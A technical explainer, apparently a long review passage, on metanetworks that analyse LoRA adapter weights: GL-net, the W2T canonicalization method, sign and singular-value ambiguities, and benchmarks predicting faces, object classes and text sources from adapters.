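Some tasks seem to need very little information from each adapted matrix. To predict CLIP scores, Putterman and colleagues averaged all the entries of each reduced product. This average equals φ̄ᵀΔWψ̄, where φ̄ and ψ̄ are the averages of the φ and ψ vectors. The MLP received just one number per adapted matrix, but the network was still the most accurate of the five models they compared on the task.

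Every φᵀΔWψ doubles when the update doubles, so GL-net can also use the update's overall size. A good test score could therefore have a simple explanation, such as longer training producing larger updates that the network learned to recognise.

Equivariant layers also do not remove the effect of the random starting matrix V₀. After one step of gradient descent, the response is −ηφᵀGV₀V₀ᵀψ, where G is the gradient and η is the learning rate. Suppose V₀ has orthonormal columns, with r = 8 and m = 4096. If ψ is the direction in which full fine-tuning would produce the largest response along φ, the adapter produces on average 8/4096 of that response. If ψ is a direction in which full fine-tuning would produce no response, V₀ still causes random responses around zero, typically √8/4096 the size of that largest response. The average response in the best direction is therefore only about three times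 the typical noise, although combining many entries makes the two easier to distinguish. This calculation holds only for the first step, because V also changes during a real training run.

### What the universality theorem covers

Putterman and colleagues prove that GL-net is universal for full-rank factors. Given any continuous function of the factors that is invariant to reparameterization, any tolerance ε, and any compact set of full-rank factors, some GL-net stays within ε of the function everywhere on the set. A compact set is bounded and contains its limit points, so the factors in it cannot come arbitrarily close to losing rank.

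The proof starts from the fact that two full-rank pairs have the same update only if they are in the same orbit. By a theorem of Dym and Gortler, every continuous invariant function on the set is then a continuous function of the updates alone. An MLP with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a compact set, so an MLP on the multiplied-out updates is universal. GL-net includes this MLP as a special case, because when Φ and Ψ are identity matrices, the linear layer changes nothing and the head multiplies out the full factors.

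For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, however, the identity has 4,096 rows, not 32. The proof therefore relies on a GL-net that computes all 16.8 million entries, the computation that the narrow layer was meant to avoid, and does not cover the network that Putterman and colleagues used in practice.

A narrow GL-net is not universal. Two updates with norms 1 and 100 can both have outputs that are all perpendicular to the 32 φ vectors. Both reduced products are then zero, so the network must produce the same output for both updates and cannot compute the norm correctly for every adapter. Further layers cannot help, because they only receive the reduced factors. This is a worst case, however. If the entries of Φ and Ψ are random and independent with mean zero, the sum of the squared entries of ΦΔWΨᵀ is on average proportional to the squared norm of the update, so a narrow network can usually estimate the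 norm reasonably well.

The theorem also gives little reason to prefer GL-net. It applies equally to an MLP on the raw factors, since an invariant function is still a continuous function of the factors' entries, and that MLP did badly in the team's experiments. Universality concerns which functions a large enough network can represent, not how many training examples it needs to learn one. Building in the symmetry should reduce that number.

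Every number that reaches GL-net's MLP depends only on the update, as do the sums in its nonlinear layer. GL-net therefore avoids a difficulty that the theorem excludes, because it gives all untrained adapters the same answer even though they lie in different orbits.

### Speed on very large base models

Earlier metanetworks mostly processed small networks, with about 80,000 weights in Lim and colleagues' work and at most around 4 million in other work. To test whether their methods would scale, Putterman and colleagues timed GL-net and four simpler MLP-based models on adapters sized for every model in the GPT-3 family, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. They assumed rank-4 adapters on one attention matrix per layer.

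They timed preprocessing on 64 adapters and prediction on 512. For the largest base model, preprocessing and prediction together took seconds per adapter at most. Preprocessing took under a second, and prediction took barely longer than for smaller models. The exception was the MLP on multiplied-out updates, which ran out of memory at the largest sizes.

The size of the input makes these results less surprising. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers and attention matrices of 12,288 by 12,288, so an adapter of this kind has about 9.4 million numbers. The smallest model has 12 layers and a width of 768, which gives about 74,000. From the smallest model to the largest, the base model grows 1,400-fold but the adapter grows only 128-fold. Multiplying out the largest adapter's low-rank factors produces updates with 14.5 billion entries, or 58 gigabytes at four bytes each, which explains the memory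 failure.

The test measured only speed. The preprint's accuracy experiments used adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a 1.5-billion-weight version of the language model Qwen2. Even for Stable Diffusion, direct evaluation is much slower than GL-net. Measuring one adapter's CLIP score meant generating pictures for 33 prompts, which took 660 passes through the generator, while GL-net needs a single pass through a much smaller network.

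### Does the output have to change by the same R?

Tran, Guérand and colleagues argue in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) that equivariance is stricter than necessary. When a metanetwork edits an adapter by outputting new factors, equivalent inputs should lead to equivalent outputs, but the edited model is the same whichever of the equivalent pairs the network outputs. If the input changes by R, the output may therefore change by some other invertible matrix R′, which can depend on both R and the input. A map with this property is quasi-equivariant.

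A program that replaces every pair of factors with its canonical form, the agreed representative of its orbit, is quasi-equivariant but not equivariant. It gives the same output for (U, V) and (UR, VR⁻ᵀ), so R′ is always the identity. A prediction, such as a test score, has to be identical for the whole orbit, so Tran and colleagues keep strict invariance for prediction tasks.

A quasi-equivariant layer can be built from an equivariant layer by transforming its output with an invertible matrix that depends on the input weights. To compute this matrix, a small network outputs an r by r matrix, and the layer takes the sine of each entry, multiplies by a small positive number ε and adds the identity. The sine keeps every entry between −1 and 1, so any ε below 1/r guarantees that the result is invertible. The matrix exponential, which always gives an invertible matrix, was also tried but proved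 slow and numerically unstable.

Tran and colleagues tested their layer on small image classifiers, on networks that each encode one picture, and on small Transformers, but not on adapters. In one test, a metanetwork ranked Transformers trained on handwritten digits by accuracy. The score was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The gains were small. The new layer raised the score from 0.905 to 0.911 with 4.5% more weights, while enlarging the original metanetwork by 58% raised it to 0.907. On Transformers trained to classify news articles, the score was 0.914 with the new layer and 0.913 with the enlarged metanetwork.

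In GL-net, the extra matrix would have no effect. If a layer outputs (UR′, VR′⁻ᵀ) instead of (U, V), each later layer passes R′ along unchanged, and it cancels when the head multiplies the factors. The same argument applies to any metanetwork whose later layers are strictly equivariant and whose head is strictly invariant. All three of the team's experiments were prediction tasks, so the theory alone does not explain why the scores improved. The way they implemented the layer may explain it.

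### The same symmetry inside attention

Attention layers have a general linear symmetry even without an adapter. Each attention layer in a Transformer has several heads, each with its own query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K. In the usual description of attention, these matrices affect the model only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ, so replacing them with W_QG and W_KG⁻ᵀ leaves the model unchanged for any invertible matrix G. The same symmetry applies to the value and output matrices, and reordering the heads also leaves the model unchanged. Members of the same team earlier developed Transformer-NFN, a metanetwork for whole Transformers whose layers are equivariant to all of these changes.

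Adapters do not have this symmetry. If an adapter changes the query matrix to W_Q + ΔW, multiplying the sum by G while W_Q stays frozen would require a new update, W_Q(G − I) + ΔWG. This update usually has rank well above r, so a rank-r adapter cannot represent it.

*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) turns a whole language model into a graph whose edges carry its weights, then processes it with a graph neural network, which can handle graphs of any size. The full version computes W_QW_Kᵀ for each head and puts the entries of the product on the edges, which makes it invariant to G. These products are much larger than the matrices they replace, and the method cannot shrink them first as GL-net does, because Φ and Ψ would tie it to one model width. Another version needs less computation because it keeps the original matrices,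 but it is invariant only to those G that reorder coordinates.

Wolanowsky and colleagues trained 4,000 small language models on Shakespeare and then fine-tuned half of them on Wikipedia with LoRA. The metanetwork had to identify the fine-tuned half. Its input was a graph of the model's weights, not an adapter's factors, and the graph left out the matrices that turn words into vectors and back. The full version reached 86.1% accuracy, the version that needs less compute 84.8%, and an older graph method 83.7%, while an MLP on the flattened weights reached 50%, no better than guessing. In a second task, predicting the mixture of texts in a model's training data, the full and lower-compute versions were practically tied. Both clearly outperformed Transformer-NFN on a set of 500 models with the same architecture, although Transformer-NFN respects the full linear symmetry of attention and the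 lower-compute version does not. At least on these tasks, covering the whole linear group seems to have mattered less than the rest of the design.

Graph methods also need more compute as the input grows. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, reduce this by merging the nodes of each layer, head or block into a single node partway through the computation. They tested this on whole image networks with up to 86 million weights. Their layers mainly respect the reordering of neurons, not general invertible matrices.

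Han and colleagues object to relying on specialised architectures. They prefer to resolve the ambiguity before the weights enter the network, so that an ordinary Transformer can process them.

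## How can the ambiguity be removed before the weights reach a network?

Researchers have tried four ways to convert equivalent files to the same numbers before a network receives them, but one removes only part of the ambiguity. The table shows what each method produces for one 4096 by 4096 matrix adapted at rank 8, and how the computation grows with n, m and r.

| Input to the network | Numbers per matrix | Computation grows as |
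|---|---|---|
| Multiplied-out update | 16,777,216 | nmr (about 134 million) |
| Singular values only | 8 | (n + m)r² (about 524,000) |
| Factors aligned to a template | 65,536 | (n + m)r² |
| Singular values and vectors | 65,544 | (n + m)r² |

### Multiplying out the update

The most direct conversion computes ΔW = UVᵀ and passes its entries to the network. R cancels in the product. If the factors have full rank, ΔW also determines the orbit, so the conversion loses only the arbitrary choice of factors within that orbit. A small change in the factors causes only a small change in the entries, a property that not all four conversions have.

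The result is large, but a method that only compares adapters never has to build it. The dot product of two updates, UVᵀ and U′V′ᵀ, can be computed from the r by r matrices UᵀU′ and VᵀV′ by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. For the two equivalent files in the worked example, these matrices are [[4, 4], [0, 1]] and [[1, 0], [−1, 1]], which gives 4 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 5. Each update has a squared norm of 2² + 1² = 5, so the cosine similarity is exactly 1, compared with 0.76 for the raw factors.

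The cosine similarity of updates would make a good baseline for searching a collection of adapters. Han and colleagues compared their search method with the cosine similarity of raw weights but not of updates, so it is unclear how much of the method's advantage would remain against this baseline.

### Singular values alone

Putterman and colleagues also gave an MLP only the r singular values of each update, following Salama and colleagues' work on dataset size. This input is tiny and fully invariant, but it contains the strengths of the update's components without their directions.

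Negating U, for example, reverses the whole update but leaves the singular values unchanged. The adapter then subtracts what it used to add to the base model's outputs, which can ruin the fine-tuned model. The diagonal matrices with entries 2, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 2 also have the same singular values, although the first matrix ignores the third input and the second matrix ignores the first input.

In one test, the network predicted which of ten image classes were in an adapter's training data. It was right 65.6% of the time when given singular values and 88.9% when given multiplied-out updates, compared with about 50% for guessing. Singular values may be enough when the label depends mainly on an update's size.

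### Aligning the factors to a template

A program can also rotate every adapter's factors towards a common template. Putterman and colleagues picked the template at random from their training adapters. If its factors are U\* and V\*, the program finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimizes

‖UQ − U\*‖² + ‖VQ − V\*‖²

where ‖ ‖ is the norm, and passes UQ and VQ to the network. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. The program computes the r by r matrix M = UᵀU\* + VᵀV\*, takes its singular value decomposition M = FDHᵀ, and sets Q = FHᵀ.

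Suppose the template is the original file from the worked example. For a file with the two columns of both factors swapped, M is [[0, 2], [5, 0]] and Q swaps the columns back. For the file produced by R = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], no Q can recover the original, because multiplying by Q cannot change the norm of a factor, and the norm of U is √5 in the original but 3 in this file. Alignment therefore removes rotations and reflections but not rescalings, such as doubling U and halving V.

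This seems to matter less in practice than one might expect. On the image-class test, Putterman and colleagues reached 87.8% with aligned factors, compared with 88.9% for multiplied-out updates and 49.6% for raw factors.

The way adapters are trained may explain this. With gradient G, small steps of plain gradient descent change U by a multiple of GV and V by the same multiple of GᵀU. UᵀU and VᵀV therefore change by the same amount, so UᵀU − VᵀV stays close to its starting value, −V₀ᵀV₀. A random V₀ has nearly perpendicular columns of nearly equal length, so this value is close to a multiple of the identity. If two equivalent full-rank files have the same difference of this form, only a rotation or reflection can relate them, and alignment removes it. Adam, the most widely used optimizer, does not preserve the difference exactly, and the argument fails for files that someone has deliberately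 rescaled.

A second weakness of alignment is that Q is unique only if M is invertible. The uniqueness proof in *Learning on LoRAs* assumes that M has distinct singular values, but this is neither necessary nor sufficient. If M is the identity, its singular values are equal, yet Q = I is the only solution. The matrix M = diag(1, 0) has distinct singular values, but both Q = I and Q = diag(1, −1) are solutions.

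Random weights would practically never make M exactly singular, but when M is close to singular, a slight change in the factors can produce a very different Q. This could be a problem for adapters trained from unrelated random initializations, because their V columns are nearly perpendicular to the template's and contribute little to M.

### QR followed by a small SVD

The fourth conversion computes the full singular value decomposition of the update, with directions as well as strengths, but never builds the n by m matrix. Han and colleagues use it in W2T, short for Weight-to-Token. It has three steps:

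1. Write U = Q_U T_U and V = Q_V T_V, where the columns of Q_U and Q_V are perpendicular unit vectors and T_U and T_V are r by r matrices with zeros below the diagonal. This is the QR decomposition (textbooks write R for the triangular matrix).
2. Compute the r by r matrix C = T_U T_Vᵀ.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of C, C = XΣYᵀ. The singular values of the update are on the diagonal of Σ, its output directions are the columns of Q_U X, and its input directions are the columns of Q_V Y.

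The method is exact because

UVᵀ = Q_U T_U T_Vᵀ Q_Vᵀ = (Q_U X) Σ (Q_V Y)ᵀ

and the columns of Q_U X and Q_V Y are again perpendicular unit vectors.

The reparameterized pair from the worked example has factors [[2, 2], [0, 1], [0, 0]] and [[1, 0], [−1, 1], [0, 0]]. For the first, the columns of Q_U are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and T_U = [[2, 2], [0, 1]]. For the second, the columns of Q_V are (0.71, −0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0.71, 0), and T_V = [[1.41, −0.71], [0, 0.71]], where 0.71 and 1.41 stand for 1/√2 and √2. Multiplying gives

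C = [[1.41, 1.41], [−0.71, 0.71]]

The rows of C are perpendicular, with lengths 2 and 1, so its singular values are 2 and 1. X is the identity, and the columns of Y are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both Q_U X and Q_V Y then have columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The original pair gives C = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], which leads to the same singular values and directions.

Han and colleagues measured a median time of 0.779 milliseconds per pair of factors for the three-step method, against 73.17 milliseconds for directly decomposing the multiplied-out update. For an adapter with 64 such pairs, the total is about 50 milliseconds instead of 4.7 seconds. The median difference between the two methods' singular values was about 3 parts in a million, which they attribute to rounding. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) uses the same three steps to analyse its adapters.

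A network can also output the canonical form. In *Prompt2Effect*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to generate adapters for a video model from a text description of a visual effect. Equivalent raw factors would give the network conflicting targets, so they replaced each target with the output directions and the input directions, each multiplied by √Σ. They report faster convergence and more stable results than with raw factors.

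Han and colleagues were concerned that canonical weights might not suit storage or direct use. The targets in *Prompt2Effect* avoid this problem because they are a pair of factors that a user can load like any other.

### One token per component

The decomposition gives r components for each adapted matrix. Each consists of an output direction u, an input direction v and a singular value σ. A Transformer takes a list of vectors called tokens, which in a language model usually stand for words or parts of words. W2T makes one token from each component.

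Two learned projections, one for u and one for v, first shorten the directions. Another learned layer combines the results into a vector z. Since u and v have length 1, z contains no information about the component's strength, so W2T adds it in a separate step known as modulation. A small network takes log(1 + σ) and outputs two vectors, γ and β, and the token is

z × (1 + tanh γ) + β

with the multiplication done entry by entry. As tanh lies between −1 and 1, the strength can multiply each entry of z by anything from 0 to 2 and then shift it. The logarithm keeps very large singular values from dominating.

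One Transformer then processes the r tokens of each adapted matrix as an unordered set, separately from those of the other matrices. W2T averages the results, with weights proportional to the singular values. In the worked example, the first component would get weight 2/3 and the second 1/3. The average becomes a single token for the matrix, and W2T adds learned vectors for the layer and the type of matrix (query or value, for instance).

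A second Transformer processes the tokens of all the matrices together. A final weighted average gives one vector for the whole adapter, its embedding, and a last layer uses this to make the prediction. Unlike GL-net's linear layers, the second Transformer can combine information from different adapted matrices at every layer. The version of W2T for adapters trained on celebrity photographs has 17.75 million weights, compared with 23.16 million for GL-net and 51.06 million for the MLP on raw factors.

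### What the checks on W2T establish

Han and colleagues applied random reparameterizations to trained adapters, 30 at each of several strengths. With the canonical form, the embeddings and predictions barely changed, even at the greatest strength, whereas both changed sharply without it. Most of this result follows from the mathematics, because a reparameterization does not change the update. The test is a useful check on the code, but it is not evidence that the embeddings contain anything useful.

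The more informative experiment removed parts of W2T and measured how well the rest predicted the attributes of the celebrity in an adapter's training photographs. The scores fell slightly without either of the Transformers, but without the canonical form they fell nearly to the level of networks that take raw factors.

However, in this last change Han and colleagues replaced the components with flattened raw factors, which brought back the ambiguity and also removed the division of each update into separate parts with known strengths. The experiment does not show how much of the drop came from each effect. GL-net, which is invariant but has no such division, scored almost as well as W2T on the same adapters. This suggests that removing the ambiguity matters most on this task, whether it is done before the weights reach the network or by the network's own layers.

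### Each component still has two possible signs

The singular value decomposition can give several results for the same orbit, whereas a canonical form should give exactly one. Flipping the signs of both u and v in a component leaves the component unchanged, since (−u)(−v)ᵀ = uvᵀ. A rank-8 update therefore has 2⁸ = 256 equally valid decompositions, and W2T would generally make different tokens from each.

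Using the same software every time does not solve this. Suppose we negate every number in both original factors in the hand calculation above. Q_U and Q_V change sign, but T_U, T_V and C stay the same. The procedure then returns (−1, 0, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0) as the first direction on both sides, although the two files are equivalent.

Han and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and assume a fixed sign convention, but they do not state the rule. Their results under random reparameterization suggest that either the code has a rule that works or the trained network has become insensitive to the signs. Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper would have to choose a rule.

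A simple rule is to flip the signs of both u and v whenever the entry of u with the largest absolute value is negative. This brings the negated file back to (1, 0, 0). The rule has a weakness when the two largest entries have almost the same absolute value. It leaves (−0.70, 0.71) alone but turns (−0.71, 0.70) into (0.71, −0.70), so two almost identical directions become almost opposite.

Another option is a network whose output does not depend on the signs. *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (Lim, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) does this for eigenvectors that describe the structure of a graph, whose signs are also arbitrary. Its SignNet processes each eigenvector v as φ(v) + φ(−v), where φ is any network. Flipping the sign of v swaps the two terms and leaves the sum unchanged.

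For adapters, the signs of u and v have to change together, as in φ(u, v) + φ(−u, −v). If SignNet processed u and v separately, it could not distinguish a component from its negative, which is also a problem with using singular values alone. The paired version needs two passes per component instead of one for each of the 256 sign combinations.

GL-net doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the update, which stays the same when u and v are both reversed.

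Choosing a canonical sign is easier for adapters than for graphs because the rows of an adapter have a fixed meaning for a given base model, so a sign rule can refer to particular rows. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) notes that some eigenvectors of graphs have no single canonical form if the method must also treat all orderings of the nodes alike. For example, swapping two nodes turns (1, −1) into its own negative, so no rule that ignores the order can prefer one sign.

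### Nearly equal singular values

A sign rule doesn't help when two singular values almost coincide. Consider these two updates:

[[1.001, 0], [0, 0.999]] and [[1, 0.001], [0.001, 1]]

Two adapter updates can both have singular values 1.001 and 0.999, with the norm of their difference only about 0.14% of the norm of either, and still have output directions 45 degrees apart. For example, the first can have output directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). W2T would then receive quite different tokens for two adapters that do almost the same thing. If the singular values are exactly equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane is equally valid.

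W2T avoids a milder version of the problem, in which small changes to two singular values swap their order. Its first Transformer treats the components as a set, so the swap doesn't affect it. However, the Transformer is still affected when the singular directions themselves mix.

Han and colleagues' test would rarely reveal this, because its random reparameterizations change the update only through rounding. A harder case is a pair of adapters trained on the same data whose updates differ by a few percent. Training would hardly ever make an adapter's singular values exactly equal. Lim and colleagues found exactly repeated eigenvalues in 64% of the molecules in one dataset, but those come from the symmetry of molecules. Han and colleagues do not report how often an adapter's singular values are nearly equal.

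For repeated eigenvalues, Lim and colleagues replace the individual vectors with a matrix that depends only on the space they span. For an adapter, one could similarly add up the terms σuvᵀ for all components with nearly equal σ, since the sum is stable even when the individual directions are not. This partly multiplies the update back out.

An untrained adapter, whose update is zero, causes a similar difficulty. It has no nonzero singular values, so its directions are arbitrary, and the weights for averaging would be zero divided by zero. Some public adapters have near-zero updates, and a screening program would need a special case for them.

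Balancing the factors and then aligning them to a balanced template could remove both the sign problem and the mixing. *Prompt2Effect* uses balanced factors, meaning that UᵀU equals VᵀV, and two balanced full-rank pairs with the same update can differ only by a rotation or reflection. The combination would therefore cover all of GL(r), and it would give similar results for similar updates wherever M is safely invertible. Neither Putterman and colleagues nor Han and colleagues report trying it.

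### Why every canonical form has jumps

No rule for choosing a canonical form can avoid every discontinuity. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that no continuous canonical form exists for d by k matrices under rotations and reflections when k is greater than d. Stacking an adapter's two factors and transposing gives an r by (n + m) matrix, so the theorem applies to the rotations and reflections in GL(r).

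A rank-1 adapter shows why a canonical form must jump somewhere. Let both U and V be the column (cos θ, sin θ), and increase θ steadily from 0 to 180 degrees. The update changes smoothly and returns to its starting value, [[1, 0], [0, 0]], but U turns from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). A canonical form must give the same factors at the start and the end, because the update is the same. If it followed the factors smoothly, it would end with the opposite signs, so it has to jump in between. Rescaling the factors cannot prevent this, because a scale factor that changes smoothly and never reaches zero cannot change sign. The sign rule above jumps at 135 degrees, where the two entries tie.

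Two very similar adapters on opposite sides of a jump in the canonical form can therefore get quite different predictions. Dym and colleagues show that a canonical form preserves the continuity of every network placed after it only if the form is continuous. A particular network may still learn to make similar predictions on both sides, but the design doesn't guarantee it. Multiplied-out updates and GL-net's reduced products don't jump, because computing them doesn't require choosing one pair of factors from the orbit.

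Putterman and colleagues' universality proof for aligned factors describes the alignment as continuous, but the theorem shows that no alignment can be continuous on the whole space. The proof doesn't need continuity, because rotating the factors in a compact set in every possible way gives another compact set, and an MLP can approximate the desired function on all of it.

The jumps may reduce accuracy only modestly in practice. Dym and colleagues turned images of handwritten digits into lists of 100 points in random order and trained a small MLP to recognise them. It reached 25.5% accuracy. Sorting the points from left to right, which is a canonical form with jumps, raised this to 85.6%, and a method without jumps reached up to 88.7%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from having any canonical form. These figures are only a rough guide, because the symmetry was the order of the points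 rather than GL(r).

A weighted frame avoids jumps by averaging the network's output over several candidate forms. Each candidate's weight in the average falls smoothly to zero before that candidate jumps. For rank-1 factors, Dym and colleagues' bound allows just two candidates, one for each sign, much like SignNet. The bound grows extremely fast with rank, reaching about 5 × 10²⁷ candidates for stacked factors of rank 8 with n = m = 4096, so in practice a program would have to draw a few at random. In the digit experiment, the method needed several draws per test example to be worthwhile. With one draw, it scored only 74.2%, well below simple sorting.

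### Training on random reparameterizations

Instead of removing the ambiguity, one could train the network on many equivalent versions of each adapter in the hope that it learns to ignore the differences. Earlier graph researchers randomly flipped signs during training, but Lim and colleagues argue that learning every combination of signs is difficult. Neither Putterman and colleagues nor Han and colleagues report training on randomly reparameterized adapters, although Han and colleagues tested on them.

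GL(r) would be a harder case than signs because it is infinite and unbounded. The experimenter would have to choose how extreme the random matrices should be, and the network might fail on files outside that range. The digit experiment included a comparable method, putting the points in a new random order at every training step. The network trained this way reached at most 22.6%, slightly worse than the one trained without it.

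## What do adapter weights reveal about the training data?

Training data leaves traces in an adapter's update, and a metanetwork can learn to recognise some of them. Its score is more impressive the further it beats what someone could have guessed without looking at the weights. For some published results, a simple guess does surprisingly well.

### Three collections of adapters

Putterman and colleagues trained nearly 8,000 adapters for their preprint, in three collections.

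| Collection | Adapters | Base model | Rank | Data behind one adapter | Training settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 3,900 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4 | 21 photos of one person, from the CelebA dataset | Random |
| Imagenette | 2,046 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 32 | One image from each of 1 to 10 classes | Fixed |
| ARC | 2,000 | Qwen2 (1.5 billion weights) | 4 | Science exam questions from some of 20 sources | Random |

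The image adapters were trained with DreamBooth, which teaches an image generator a new subject from a handful of pictures. For each celebrity adapter, the team randomly picked a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.003, between 100 and 200 training steps, a batch size and a word for the prompt. The updates therefore vary in size for reasons unrelated to the face.

Imagenette is a set of pictures of ten very different classes of object. The team trained two adapters for each of the 1,023 possible combinations of one or more classes. All the adapters were trained for 150 steps with the same learning rate and prompt, so they differ only in their training images and random seeds.

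The ARC questions come from 20 sources, such as the Ohio Achievement Tests. Each adapter's training data left out a random selection of these sources. The learning rate varied a hundredfold between runs, and the number of epochs (passes through the data), the batch size and other settings varied too.

### Faces

Each celebrity adapter has labels for five yes-or-no attributes, such as facial hair. CelebA's labels are noisy, so Putterman and colleagues chose the five that an earlier audit had found most reliable and took the majority label over each person's 21 photos. GL-net predicted 91.3% of the labels correctly. An MLP reached 89.1% with multiplied-out updates, 87.2% with aligned factors, 77.3% with singular values and 72.4% with raw factors.

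The network given raw factors probably learned to always give the most common answer. Its score did not vary between repeated runs, and its loss was almost the same on the training adapters (0.551) as on the test adapters (0.554), as we would expect if it ignored its input. Compared with that baseline, GL-net reduced the error rate by about two thirds, from 27.6% to 8.7%.

Predictions from singular values beat the baseline by only five points, even though singular values fully describe an update's size. Most of the information about faces must therefore be in the update's directions. This also makes it unlikely that the better networks were only detecting how long or how fast an adapter had trained.

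A model could also take a shortcut by recognising people who appear in both the training and test sets. Han and colleagues ruled this out in their own celebrity collection by training only one adapter for each of 10,177 people. GL-net and their W2T both did well on this collection, so good results don't require recognising repeated people.

### Objects

The ten-class test described earlier used the Imagenette adapters. Guessing gives about 50% on this test, while GL-net reached 90.4% and the multiplied-out updates gave 88.9%.

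Someone who knew only how many of the ten classes an adapter had been trained on could score above 50% by answering "present" for every class if the number was above five and "absent" for every class if it was below. This strategy gets eight of the ten answers right for an adapter trained on eight classes, and averages 62.3% over all 1,023 combinations.

The MLP with singular values scored only slightly higher, at 65.6%, so it may have learned little beyond the number of classes. GL-net scored far higher, so it must have learned to recognise particular classes. It still makes roughly one mistake per adapter, and if its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten classes right for only about 36% of adapters.

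Two features of the collection may have made the task easier. Because there are two adapters for each combination of classes, a random split would often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Putterman and colleagues also do not say whether each class had the same picture in every adapter. If it did, the network could have learned to recognise ten pictures rather than ten kinds of object.

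### The number of images

In 2024, Salama and colleagues introduced the task of estimating dataset size from adapter weights. They noticed that dataset size correlates with the magnitude of the weights' singular values. Their method mostly finds known adapters with similar singular values and predicts from their dataset sizes.

*Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models* (Duszenko and Bielak, 2025) describes a dataset of about 2,000 adapters, saved at different points in training to give 25,000 samples in total. Snapshots from one run resemble each other, so a fair test has to keep them all on the same side of the train-test split.

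Putterman and colleagues repeated the task on Imagenette, where the dataset size is the number of classes. The most common size is five, so always guessing five would be right for 24.6% of the collection. Singular values were by far the best input, giving exactly the right size in 73.1% of cases, although they had been very poor for identifying classes. GL-net was right in only 46.8% of cases.

Putterman and colleagues suggest that GL-net predicts which classes are present and counts them. To test this idea, they calculated how often such a count would be correct. Suppose the network is wrong about each class with probability 9.6%, independently, and equally often in both directions. The count is then right whenever the number of classes it misses equals the number it wrongly adds. For an adapter with five classes, the cases are:

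- no mistakes: 0.904¹⁰, or 36.4%
- one missed and one wrongly added: 10.3%
- two missed and two wrongly added: 0.5%

Larger numbers of mistakes barely change the total, which is about 47.2% for five classes. Averaging over all sizes, weighted by how common they are, gives 46.1%, close to GL-net's 46.8%. Adding up the answers of a GL-net trained to identify classes gave the right size 43.5% of the time.

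The table compares this calculation with the measured results. The preprint gives the calculated figures for singular values and GL-net. The other three come from applying the same formula to the preprint's class scores.

| Input or network | Class labels right | Sizes right if it counted classes | Sizes right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 65.6% | 21% | 73.1% |
| GL-net | 90.4% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
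| Multiplied-out updates | 88.9% | 42% | 31.6% |
| Aligned factors | 87.8% | 40% | 35.2% |
| Raw factors | 49.6% | 18% | 20.9% |

Singular values clearly predict size in some other way, since counting classes would give only 21%. Counting fits GL-net's score well, but the networks with multiplied-out updates and aligned factors scored lower than they would have by counting. Even for GL-net, similar scores don't prove that it counts classes. A stronger test would check whether GL-net gets the size wrong on the same adapters where its class predictions add up to the wrong total.

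The singular values probably reflect how often training repeated each image. Every run had 150 steps with one image per step, so the image in a one-image dataset came up about 150 times, while each image in a ten-image dataset came up about 15 times. Repeating one image pushes the weights in much the same direction at every step, but the direction varies when the images differ. This should affect the total size of the update and how evenly it is spread over its components.

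The fixed training settings make the effect of the number of images on the singular values much easier to detect. If the learning rate had varied thirtyfold, as it did for the celebrity adapters, it would also have affected the singular values, perhaps far more than the number of images did. The 73.1% figure therefore applies to someone who already knows the training recipe. GL-net can detect the size of an update, but it fitted its training adapters almost perfectly (loss 0.005) without learning a rule that carried over to new ones.

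### Sources of text

The ARC task is to tell which sources of exam questions were in an adapter's training data. It covers 19 of the 20 sources, because every adapter's training data included the largest, Mercury. The scores were much lower than for images: 62.5% with multiplied-out updates, 60.5% for GL-net, 55.1% with singular values, 55.0% with aligned factors and 51.6% with raw factors. Putterman and colleagues suggest a connection with earlier work that found it hard to tell whether a language model had trained on a particular text.

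Even 62.5% does not show that the network could identify any sources. For each adapter, the team drew a whole number s from 1 to 19, with every value equally likely, and dropped s of the 19 sources at random. Some adapters therefore lost nearly all of them and others lost hardly any. Someone who knew only s could answer "dropped" for every source if s was 10 or more, and "kept" for every source otherwise. They would get the larger of s and 19 − s answers right out of 19. Over all values of s, this averages

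(18 + 17 + … + 10 + 10 + 11 + … + 19) / (19 × 19) = 271/361 ≈ 75.1%

This is a calculation from the sampling rule in the preprint's appendix, and Putterman and colleagues do not report it. Always answering "dropped" gives 52.6%, slightly more than the network with raw factors achieved.

The strategy depends only on whether s is at least 10. A network that predicted this correctly three times out of four, whatever the value of s, would score about 62.5% without recognising any source.

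The weights could contain a clue to s, because dropping sources leaves fewer questions and therefore fewer training steps for the same number of epochs and batch size. But the clue must be faint, since Mercury supplies many of the questions in every case and the learning rate also affects the update. Singular values, which worked well for counting images, scored only 55.1% here.

The best networks may have learned a little about s, about individual sources, or both. One could test this by comparing only adapters that had lost the same number of sources. Within such a group, knowing s would not help, so any success above the base rate would have to come from recognising individual sources.

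### W2T's comparison

Han and colleagues tested W2T against GL-net and several networks with raw factors on three larger collections. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random adapter with an attribute scores higher than a random adapter without it. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is chance.

| | People (CelebA) | Birds (CUB) | Emotions (GoEmotions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 10,177 | 11,788 | 20,000 |
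| Data behind one adapter | 21 photos of one person | One photo | One short text |
| Yes-or-no labels per adapter | 40 | 312 | 28 |
| W2T | 89.64 | 73.72 | 61.25 |
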